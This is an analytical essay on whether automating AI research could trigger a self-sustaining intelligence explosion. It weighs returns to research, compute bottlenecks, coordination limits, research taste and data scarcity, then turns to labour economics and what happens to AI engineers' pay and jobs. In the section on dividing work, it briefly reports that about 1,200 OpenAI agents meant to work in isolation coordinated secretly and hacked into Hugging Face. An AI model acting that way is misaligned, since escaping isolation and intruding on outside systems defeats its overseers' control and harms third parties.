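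The evidence suggests that the loop was not sustaining itself at Anthropic on average between early 2025 and spring 2026. The largest known errors in the 9% figure make it too high, and the check using γ also gives a low result. The published figures are too coarse to show whether the latest models have crossed the threshold.

### Why Forethought's estimate is higher

Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought examined whether software improvements alone could cause an explosion with a fixed amount of hardware. They concluded that this was "at least decently likely" if AI could already do all AI research and people did not step in to prevent it.

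The analysis depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. When both grow steadily, *r* equals the return to research. Its best evidence came from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software varied widely.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
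| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for gains that these figures leave out. Counting better tools around a model and faster ways of running it, as well as improvements in training, might double *r*. Counting new abilities, as well as more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. This gave them a range of roughly 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had made all the past progress while their computing power was growing, and some gains may have depended on that growth.

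Cunningham and colleagues use a return of one, which falls inside both ranges, so the two groups do not differ much on how quickly ideas become harder to find. They differ mainly in how much of the research they assume AI does. Eth and Davidson assume AI does all of it, so doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research workforce, and the loop sustains itself whenever *r* is above one. Cunningham and colleagues look at laboratories where people still direct the research. At 9% a point, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points and raises research effort by only about 48%. With a return of one, the next doubling needs 100% more effort, so the loop does not sustain itself.

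If the return *r* were 1.8 or more, a 48% gain would already be enough to sustain the loop. Eth and Davidson's range includes 1.8, but using their figure in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would count some of the gain twice. Eth and Davidson raised *r* to account for new abilities, which Cunningham and colleagues count separately through the ECI.

Automating all research could therefore take a laboratory past the threshold even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the current rate. This is the best argument for taking Good's scenario seriously, but it assumes that a laboratory has automated all its research, which none has yet done, and that extra AI researchers can replace every other scarce input, including chips for experiments.

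Progress could be very fast even without an explosion. Eth and Davidson assume that software capacity doubles in a month when AI first takes over all of the research. On that assumption, with an *r* of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, each about 35% longer than the one before. Progress slows, but software capacity still rises about 30-fold in less than a year, starting from systems that can already do a top researcher's job. With an *r* of 3, the later doublings take 19 days, then 12, then about 8 and 5. An engineer wondering whether AI will soon take over her work would notice little difference between the two cases at first.

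### What forecasters expect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, includes forecasts of the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects.

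The figures come from a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The question covered any two-year period before 2029 and measured progress in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Compressing six years of AI progress into two would probably require much faster gains in efficiency. Training compute has grown about four- to fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown at least 12-fold a year. Six years at that rate is a gain of about three million times. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, efficiency would have to improve more than 400-fold a year to reach that total in two years, doubling five to six times as often as before. Both groups thought growth in computing power was unlikely to speed up much, and that post-training was the most likely to accelerate.

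The forecasts also don't directly measure whether the acceleration would sustain itself. A surge of investment could in principle triple the pace of AI progress without a self-sustaining loop, and a loop that had only just passed the threshold might take years to triple it.

METR warns that the survey offers only suggestive evidence. It included eight specialists, one of whom had a doctorate in computer science, and ten superforecasters. On several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. The survey is from August 2025, before the coding agents behind Anthropic's recent gains.

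People closer to the laboratories give higher odds for a related event. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without people will exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would meet Favaro and Clark's definition of recursive self-improvement, but each successor could still take longer to build than the last. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), superforecasters were more optimistic about capabilities than experts. Their median forecast was that AI would complete 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

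The pilot survey also asked forecasters how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple before 2029 if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. With that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the specialists' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Much of the original gap therefore came from doubt about whether AI would reach that level. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought such a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

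## What can slow the loop: compute, judgement, time and data

In the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, research effort is a single quantity that combines people, AI researchers and chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, a laboratory can add only AI researchers, and the loop depends on how well they can substitute for more chips. Suppose the laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a month. With ten times as many researchers, it may have ten times as many ideas, but it can still test only 100 of them a month. The researchers can choose those 100 more carefully and learn more from each, so research will speed up, though probably not tenfold.

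### More researchers on the same chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input replaces another. When researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep costs down will use σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one, in which case the scarcer input limits the result.

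Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard formula to AI research:

pace of progress = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*K* is the compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, human or AI. The halves give them equal weight. If σ is below one, ρ (rho) is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace approaches a ceiling that depends only on compute. The table shows the speed-up when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

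| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The lower rows are close together at ten times the labour, so a laboratory would learn little about its ceiling from its early gains.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how σ affects the loop in a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its researchers. If σ is above one, the loop can run away under much the same condition as in Eth and Davidson's analysis, where software must double more than once for each doubling of research. If σ is below one, the loop can run away only if past discoveries alone make new ones come faster and faster. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set off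 the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined the two between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 data points describes one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting σ of 2.58 implies that compute and staff are strong substitutes.

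Their other estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. The companies kept paying for bigger experiments instead of replacing them with staff. This gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

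So the same data support both answers, and the data are poor. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-size experiments each company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. By contrast, Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 show final training runs taking less than a tenth of research compute, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and other colleagues, call the findings inconclusive.

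### Cheaper experiments

Epoch AI had earlier used a σ of 0.7, taken from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon end. In the table, that value corresponds to a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Forethought objects that the comparison treats chips as the fixed input, when researchers need experiments. Even if the number of chips is fixed, making algorithms twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so both inputs grow together.

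That works only if researchers can keep experimenting on models of the same capability. Suppose instead that each useful experiment has to be 1% of the size of the final training run. A laboratory with enough research compute for ten final runs can then do 1,000 experiments. If efficiency doubles, the final model and the experimental models all improve, but the laboratory can still do only 1,000 experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation depends on this point.

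Forethought replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. If experiments 0.1% the size of the final run were enough, the laboratory could run 10,000 of them. Forethought also argues that near-frontier experiments do not seem strictly necessary. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

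The historical answer is a good reason to doubt the extreme case, in which only near-frontier experiments count. But total compute for experiments grew quickly throughout those ten years, so the history does not show what would happen if it stopped growing. There is also evidence on the other side. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances by the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the biggest ones took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some innovations help more as training runs grow fits this.

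Forethought also objects to using factory data at all. Factory studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing about twofold, while a software explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas the loop is supposed to produce cleverer ones. In a survey Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Forethought also finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold.

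A research note that Forethought describes as rough concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly slow the loop in its early stages. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This estimate is a guess that depends mostly on the claim about the ceiling, which came from conversations with AI researchers rather than measurements.

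### Dividing the work

The formula also assumes that any number of researchers can work usefully at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes this. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many of the same product, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce only one idea. Some research steps must also happen in order. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them worked on it, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it.

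Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds an input he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways to organise them, limits useful research effort. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but separate useful work for only 10,000, adding another million achieves nothing until it finds better ways to organise them.

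The outcome depends on how fast those methods improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion is unchanged.
- If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

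AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Although this was hacking rather than research, it shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves.

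Copies of an AI model have the disadvantage of thinking alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert writes that today's agents also tend to propose similar solutions. He adds that people can direct only so many agents well. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four, and a few researchers can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Lambert expects AI models to reach a similar limit when they direct other agents, though he gives no evidence for that.

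Nobody knows how severe the problem is, because the standard models leave it out. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a task such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed period. The limit would be the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit moves. He still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion.

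### Research taste and training time

When chips are scarce, a laboratory's choice of experiments matters more. Researchers call the ability to choose them well "taste". For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. This would multiply research labour by 900, while compute would keep growing at its recent rate.

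The interviewees guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. Most thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. In the formula above, a 900-fold increase in labour gives a speed-up of 2 to 20 times if σ is between about 0.5 and 0.93, so even the most optimistic guess implies that compute and labour are complements. These values of σ depend on giving compute and labour equal weight, but they provide an independent check on Forethought's range of 0.83 to 1, and overlap only the lower half of it.

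The interviewees disagreed most about research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. One argued that people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI that found more of those could make a big difference. They broadly agreed that automation would help small experiments most, because writing the code for them takes longer than running them. But some methods work only on larger models. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers helps models the size of GPT-3 but may do nothing for one the size of GPT-2.

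The interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and the interviewers found the five through their own professional contacts. The evidence on AI's taste has changed since then. In their 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cite studies in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work and which steps to take next. But choosing from a list of options is easier than coming up with them, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' two case studies still failed to satisfy the original researchers.

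Taste is also hard to track. Toner and colleagues rank AI research skills by difficulty, from engineering through running experiments to proposing ideas and setting direction. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and warn there may be little sign of progress on them until shortly before full automation.

Their July 2025 workshop brought together people from AI companies, universities and government. Participants agreed that AI companies already used AI to speed up their research, and that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. They disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off. Some expected AI to take over more of the work until people were no longer needed. Others thought that a few tasks would be hard to automate and would limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law, or that each advance would create new kinds of work for people.

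New evidence may not end this disagreement, because both sides can explain why a surprising result will not last. In 2025, AI models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could treat this as a sign of limited intelligence, while optimists could blame poor software that engineers would soon fix. When AI automates another task, optimists see it as a step towards automating the rest, and sceptics reply that the task was unusually easy to define and check.

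A lab also has to wait for its models to train, which can take three months or more. Extra chips can run more experiments at once, but within each run many calculations have to wait for earlier ones, and Trammell notes that only advances such as faster chips can speed up that sequence. A lab that triples its efficiency might train an equally good model in one month instead of three, but it would then have used the gain to save time rather than to build a better model. It can also keep improving an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch. No one has good evidence of how much either method can help.

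### Data, and gains that stay narrow

Cunningham and colleagues say AI might get much better at AI research but not at everything else, partly because data about other kinds of work is scarce. Narrow gains can also stall the loop itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute use tenfold, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so efficiency rises by about 80%. Another tenfold cut brings the total to 50.5, and efficiency rises by only 9%. Some processes also have little room to improve. Low-level code that already gets 50% of the possible speed out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making inference more efficient, and less with new network designs.

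Lambert thinks the loop will favour what is easy to measure. Agents can already lower a model's loss on a test, but a lower loss does not guarantee that people will find the model more useful. In post-training, he says, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers balance many goals, a skill that current tests of AI researchers barely cover. He also recalls that excitement about AutoML, a set of techniques for automating the choice of network designs and settings, peaked during his doctorate between 2017 and 2022, but AutoML never changed his job.

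He concludes that self-improvement is real but "lossy". Friction reduces the gain from each turn of the loop, so he expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. His prediction is hard to test because he also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, so AI's growing share of research at Anthropic fits both his view and a more explosive one. His AutoML example is weaker than it looks, because those tools searched through options that people had listed, while a language model can write new code.

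*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) extends the argument about measurement. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise. It could practise programming because the internet is full of programs, which are the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Learning from these, he says, is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

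Reed therefore doubts that automated researchers in a data centre could quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. They might learn to use data more efficiently, but that doesn't help where there is no data. They could simulate the missing tasks, but without access to the real ones they could not tell whether the simulation was any good. Even in programming, maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known benchmark. And some information, such as what customers will buy, does not exist until someone offers them the product. Developers would first have to put AI to work throughout the economy, which takes time.

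The usual reply is that an AI that learns fast enough could pick up each job as it goes, as capable people do. Toner and colleagues treat this as an open question and suggest tracking whether AI needs fewer examples to learn a new task as research becomes more automated. Forethought considered the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect, but doubts that a shortage of data would stop an acceleration. Reed says his own claim is partly a guess.

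Even if Reed is right, the shortage of data would affect AI research least. Laboratories have unmatched records of how their own staff work, and an agent can often find out within hours whether a change to the code helped. The shortage would therefore limit the loop's effect on the rest of the economy much more than it would limit the loop itself. Taken on its own, Reed's argument implies that AI engineers could face automation well before people whose work leaves less of a record.

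### The case that AI could overcome these limits

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, is the most prominent argument that the loop might get past all these obstacles. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two people who wrote Forethought's report on a software explosion. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and agree that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, but they think newer systems are probably approaching that point.

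| Limit | Their reason for thinking it might not hold | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | After full automation, researchers could multiply faster than the difficulty rises | Estimates from three areas of AI research |
| Compute for experiments | Researchers may extrapolate better from small experiments | Mixed |
| Data | Models can learn from their own attempts where checking is quick | Good for mathematics and coding, unclear elsewhere |
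| Tasks that resist automation | Fast enough automation of the others could compensate | A theoretical model of software and hardware together |
| Training time | Post-training, and more efficient training | No direct evidence |

Their strongest evidence is on the first limit. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the return to research, which must exceed one for progress to accelerate after full automation, at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Using the average of these estimates, the 22 authors calculate that each doubling of training efficiency, which now takes about 4.5 months, might take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as today.

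This calculation is optimistic. The three estimates are very uncertain, and for two of them the 90% range extends below one, where progress would slow down instead. The average estimate also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which is hard to believe because Trammell and most economists expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, and the return to research stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

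The calculation's largest problem is that it leaves out limits on compute and data, as the 22 authors say. Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from laboratories' own inputs, in which compute accounts for about two thirds of research and labour for one third. If σ is one, doubling the researchers while the chips stay fixed would then raise research effort by only 26%. This cuts the return to research to about a third of its value, which is below one. If the same division applied to the 22 authors' figures, each doubling of efficiency would take nearly 50% longer than the last, and the loop would fade.

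The estimates could also be too low. Like the figures that Eth and Davidson raised, they mostly leave out gains outside pre-training, and they may undervalue smarter AI relative to more copies of the same AI. The 22 authors list these points alongside reasons the estimates might be too high, and do not claim to know which matter more.

They concede that, on the limited data available from Whitfill and Wu, a software explosion is not possible if the experiments researchers need grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether experiments need to grow this way. Ho and Whitfill propose ways to find out, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much less the teams with fewer chips discover.

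## Are the researchers replaced? What labour economics says

Premise 4 is that engineers lose work or pay as AI does more of their job. This can be false even if the earlier premises are true, because the effect on engineers depends on which work AI leaves to people and how much of that work the laboratory wants.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. David Autor helped to develop this view in the early 2000s, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built it into a model of automation. In their model, an employer gives each task to a person or a machine, depending on which does it more cheaply. When a machine takes over a task, demand for workers changes in three ways:

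- Displacement: people no longer do the task, so the employer needs less of their time.
- Productivity: the product gets cheaper, so the employer makes more of it and needs more of the tasks that people still do.
- Reinstatement: new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

If agents start to write a laboratory's code, its engineers lose that work. But the laboratory also runs more experiments, so people have more results to interpret, and somebody has to design tests for the agents. The engineers could end up with more or less work, depending on the sizes of these effects.

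Autor stresses that automating some tasks can raise the value of the rest. If a laboratory can do only one large training run, and AI lets its staff prepare ten candidate methods instead of two, someone who can pick the best one becomes more useful. He also explained that tasks requiring judgement were hard to automate for so long because people know more than they can put into words, so programmers could not write down the rules. This protects workers less than it used to, because language models learn from examples and do not need the rules.

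Pay also depends on which tasks machines do. Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that when machines do the easier tasks, the remaining work demands more skill, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. When machines do the harder tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls even if employment grows. If the hardest part of research engineering was writing fast code for thousands of chips, and agents do that while engineers only check that the results look right, a laboratory might employ more engineers and pay each less.

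### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a research job consists of ten tasks that each take a tenth of the working week, and AI reduces the time needed for nine of them to almost nothing. Each researcher can now spend the whole week on the tenth task, so she produces ten times as much research. A laboratory with 100 researchers then needs only 50 if it wants five times as much research, but 200 if it wants twenty times as much. Employment stays the same only if it wants exactly ten times as much.

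That would be plausible if researchers' pay were the only cost, because the laboratory could buy ten times as much research for the same money. But research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. At that share, a $1 million project would have needed about $333,000 of staff time and $667,000 of compute. AI cuts the staff cost to $33,000, but the project still costs $700,000. With an unchanged budget, the laboratory can afford 43% more projects, which need only 14 of its 100 researchers. To keep all 100 busy, it has to increase its budget sevenfold.

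OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled in a year. Even at that pace, a sevenfold rise in budgets would take a little over three years. In this example, researchers keep their jobs only if AI needs longer than that to take over the nine tasks.

The example also shows that improving efficiency can protect jobs. If an engineer halves the compute each experiment needs, the project costs about $367,000, and the laboratory can keep all its researchers busy on less than four times its old budget. Cheaper experiments therefore increase demand for the people who still do the tenth task, while cheaper agents mainly help to automate the other nine.

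Once AI can also do the tenth task, no laboratory has a reason to pay a person more than AI costs for the same work. If an agent can do an hour of a researcher's work for $200, her pay cannot stay above $200 an hour. This ceiling halves each time the cost of running the agent halves. If the cost halved every eight months, which is Ho and colleagues' estimate for training compute, the ceiling would fall to $25 within two years. At this stage, engineers who make agents cheaper directly reduce what they can earn.

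Chips could become scarce enough to slow the fall. If other companies want the same chips, their price rises, and so does the cost of the agent. A lab with too few chips might also keep some people for work where agents have the smallest advantage. But those people would still have to accept pay below the ceiling, so falling pay is a safer prediction for this stage than mass unemployment.

The example implies that pay can rise for years and then fall. While one task remains that only people can do, the few who do it well become more valuable. High pay for researchers therefore does not show that their jobs are safe from automation.

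### Competing with one's own past work

Demand for engineers could fall even before AI reaches the tenth task, because software keeps working after they have finished writing it. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) centres an economic model on this effect. In the model, as summarised by The Journalist's Resource, an economy produces with two inputs, capital and code. Skilled workers write the code, and as more of it survives from year to year, the old code competes with the people who write new code.

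In an example with invented numbers, an industry uses 100 units of code a year, and each engineer writes one unit a year. If code lasts only one year, the industry needs 100 engineers. Then code becomes more durable, and 70% of it is still useful the following year. Durable code is better value, so customers now want 200 units.

| Year | Code left over from before | New code needed | Engineers employed |
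|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| First year after | 70 | 130 | 130 |
| Second year after | 140 | 60 | 60 |
| Every later year | 140 | 60 | 60 |

Engineers enjoy a boom and then lose more than half their jobs, even though customers use twice as much code as before. In Benzell and colleagues' model, demand for coders also rises at first, then falls as old code accumulates.

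In the model of Benzell and colleagues, the damage extends beyond the programmers. The young save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the economy's capital. When wages fall, people save less and buy less, so the machines, in their words, "undermine their customer base". Under some conditions everyone ends up worse off. Redistribution aimed at particular skills and generations can prevent this, but blunt policies can make it worse. Their example is forcing developers to make their technology open source.

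*Robots*, a companion paper by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), finds that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when people save little and when customers treat goods that machines can make as close substitutes for goods they cannot. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robot productivity leave people worse off, while large ones benefit them in the long run.

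Neither paper is about AI laboratories, and code in *Robots Are Us* cannot write more code. An AI model trained on engineers' corrections stores their expertise in a form that can do new work, so it may compete with them more strongly than old software would. But old work in AI loses value quickly. A coding agent can be out of date within months, and somebody has to build the next one. *Robots Are Us* also assumes that old code replaces new code, though old code can make new code more valuable. Researchers found plenty of other work after Theano automated their gradient calculations.

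### Pay and hiring so far

The best-known figures on researchers' pay do not support premise 4. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although a senior Meta executive disputed this. Later that summer the New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Laboratories also kept hiring as AI took over more of the work. Anthropic, for example, was still adding staff in 2026 while the share of its research that Claude led was rising.

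The ten-task example can explain such offers. If a researcher directs $500 million of compute and her decisions waste less of it than her colleagues' would, by 10% of the total, she saves $50 million. The more of the routine work AI does, the more a laboratory's results depend on decisions like hers. But high pay also fits the boom in *Robots Are Us*. A third possibility is that pay is high because companies expect to automate AI research soon and badly want the best people until then.

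The largest offers also went to very few people. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division while still recruiting for its newest research team. A company can therefore raise pay for its best researchers and still reduce its demand for other AI staff.

Beginners may be the first to lose out, and this would not show up in layoffs because the laboratory would just hire fewer of them. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have studied this across the American economy using payroll records. Their first paper, in August 2025, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of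 young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

The cause of the decline is disputed. It began around the time ChatGPT appeared, in November 2022, but American interest rates had been rising since March of that year, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Young programmers would have suffered from that even without AI. The Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the American economy was not changing unusually fast, which suggests that AI's overall effect was small. But a measure of the whole economy could easily miss a change that mainly affects beginners in a few occupations.

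The Stanford economists reply that the gap remains when they compare workers within the same company and when they leave out computer occupations. They also found the decline mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate work, rather than to assist them. These findings make interest rates alone an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how much of the 19% is due to AI.

Software developers are among the workers most exposed to AI, so the finding plausibly extends to junior engineers at AI laboratories. Beginners tend to get the well-defined tasks that agents now do best. If laboratories stop hiring beginners, too few people may later know how to do the tasks that still need people. The remaining experts would be scarcer and better paid, and the loss would fall mostly on people who never entered the profession.

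### The case that people keep their work

In his ICML keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published with his slides, Narayanan makes the fullest argument that researchers will still have work. He divides software engineering into three layers. The first is deciding what to build, which includes understanding customers and writing a specification. The second is coding and debugging. The third is delivery, which means testing, integrating and maintaining the software and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. He argues that AI compresses only the second layer, which he thinks was perhaps a third of the work before AI.

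If a third of the work no longer takes engineers any time, each engineer is 1.5 times as productive, and demand has to grow by only half to keep everyone employed, far less than the tenfold growth in the ten-task example. Narayanan adds that the work of deciding and delivering is arguably growing as execution takes less time. He also rejects the idea that coding agents have already put engineers out of work. In every case he and his colleagues examined, the company that announced layoffs was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI.

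He supports this with historical examples. Each generation of programming tools has made engineers nearly ten times as productive, yet he estimates that employment in software engineering has grown roughly 10,000-fold. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to open, and the number of tellers grew. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years, but their number has risen. Translation software was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, and employment of translators has stayed roughly stable.

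These cases show that demand can grow enough to make up for nine lost tasks, which is the best-supported part of Narayanan's argument. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the tenth task is automated too, because in all of them the machines left something important for people to do. Cash machines took over only some of the tellers' tasks, but a later technology, phone banking, reduced customers' need for branches, and American banks have cut a large share of their tellers since about 2010.

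Narayanan's strongest evidence about current AI is on reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time could succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it could fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. Both agents would get the same benchmark score, but a laboratory could hand seven of a researcher's ten tasks to the first, while somebody would have to check all ten if the second did them. His group measured several aspects of reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Ability scores rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

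Narayanan does not expect any laboratory milestone to end people's jobs, because most of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. After electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to realise that they should reorganise the whole factory. Narayanan expects the same kind of reorganisation with AI, over decades. He lists the main barriers as reliability, connecting AI to existing systems, knowledge that professionals have never written down, and regulation.

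Most of these barriers are lower in an AI laboratory. It builds its own agents and runs them on its own systems, and it can record how its staff work. Few rules stop it from letting an agent run an experiment. Of Narayanan's four barriers, reliability protects AI researchers most, and laboratories have strong reasons to improve it. His timescale of decades is therefore more convincing for lawyers and nurses than for the engineers in his audience.

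He does expect their jobs to change a lot. He compares them to sailors, who once both rowed and steered the same small boat. When engines took over the rowing, steering became specialised work with many separate roles. He sees AI researchers moving similarly from building systems to evaluating them, and guesses that evaluation papers might make up about half of a conference like ICML. Similarly, over twenty years ago, demand for programmers, who mainly write code, began to diverge from demand for software engineers, who also decide what to build.

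Steering a ship takes far fewer people than rowing one, though. An ancient Greek trireme had 170 oarsmen, while a modern container ship carries far more cargo with a crew of about 25. People could still make a living at sea because trade grew enormously. AI can also take over parts of evaluation, and Anthropic already uses Claude to judge whether Claude's own coding sessions succeeded.

### Which jobs go first

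Narayanan remarks that AI researchers have had to face the question of how to adapt to AI before the lawyers and journalists he used to advise. Some people think this order is no accident and that AI development will be the first skilled occupation that can be fully automated. One reason is that engineers already know what good work looks like in their own field, whereas to automate accounting they first have to learn this from accountants. AI researchers also compete to automate their own work, and their employers pay them for it, while a radiologist may not want to train her replacement.

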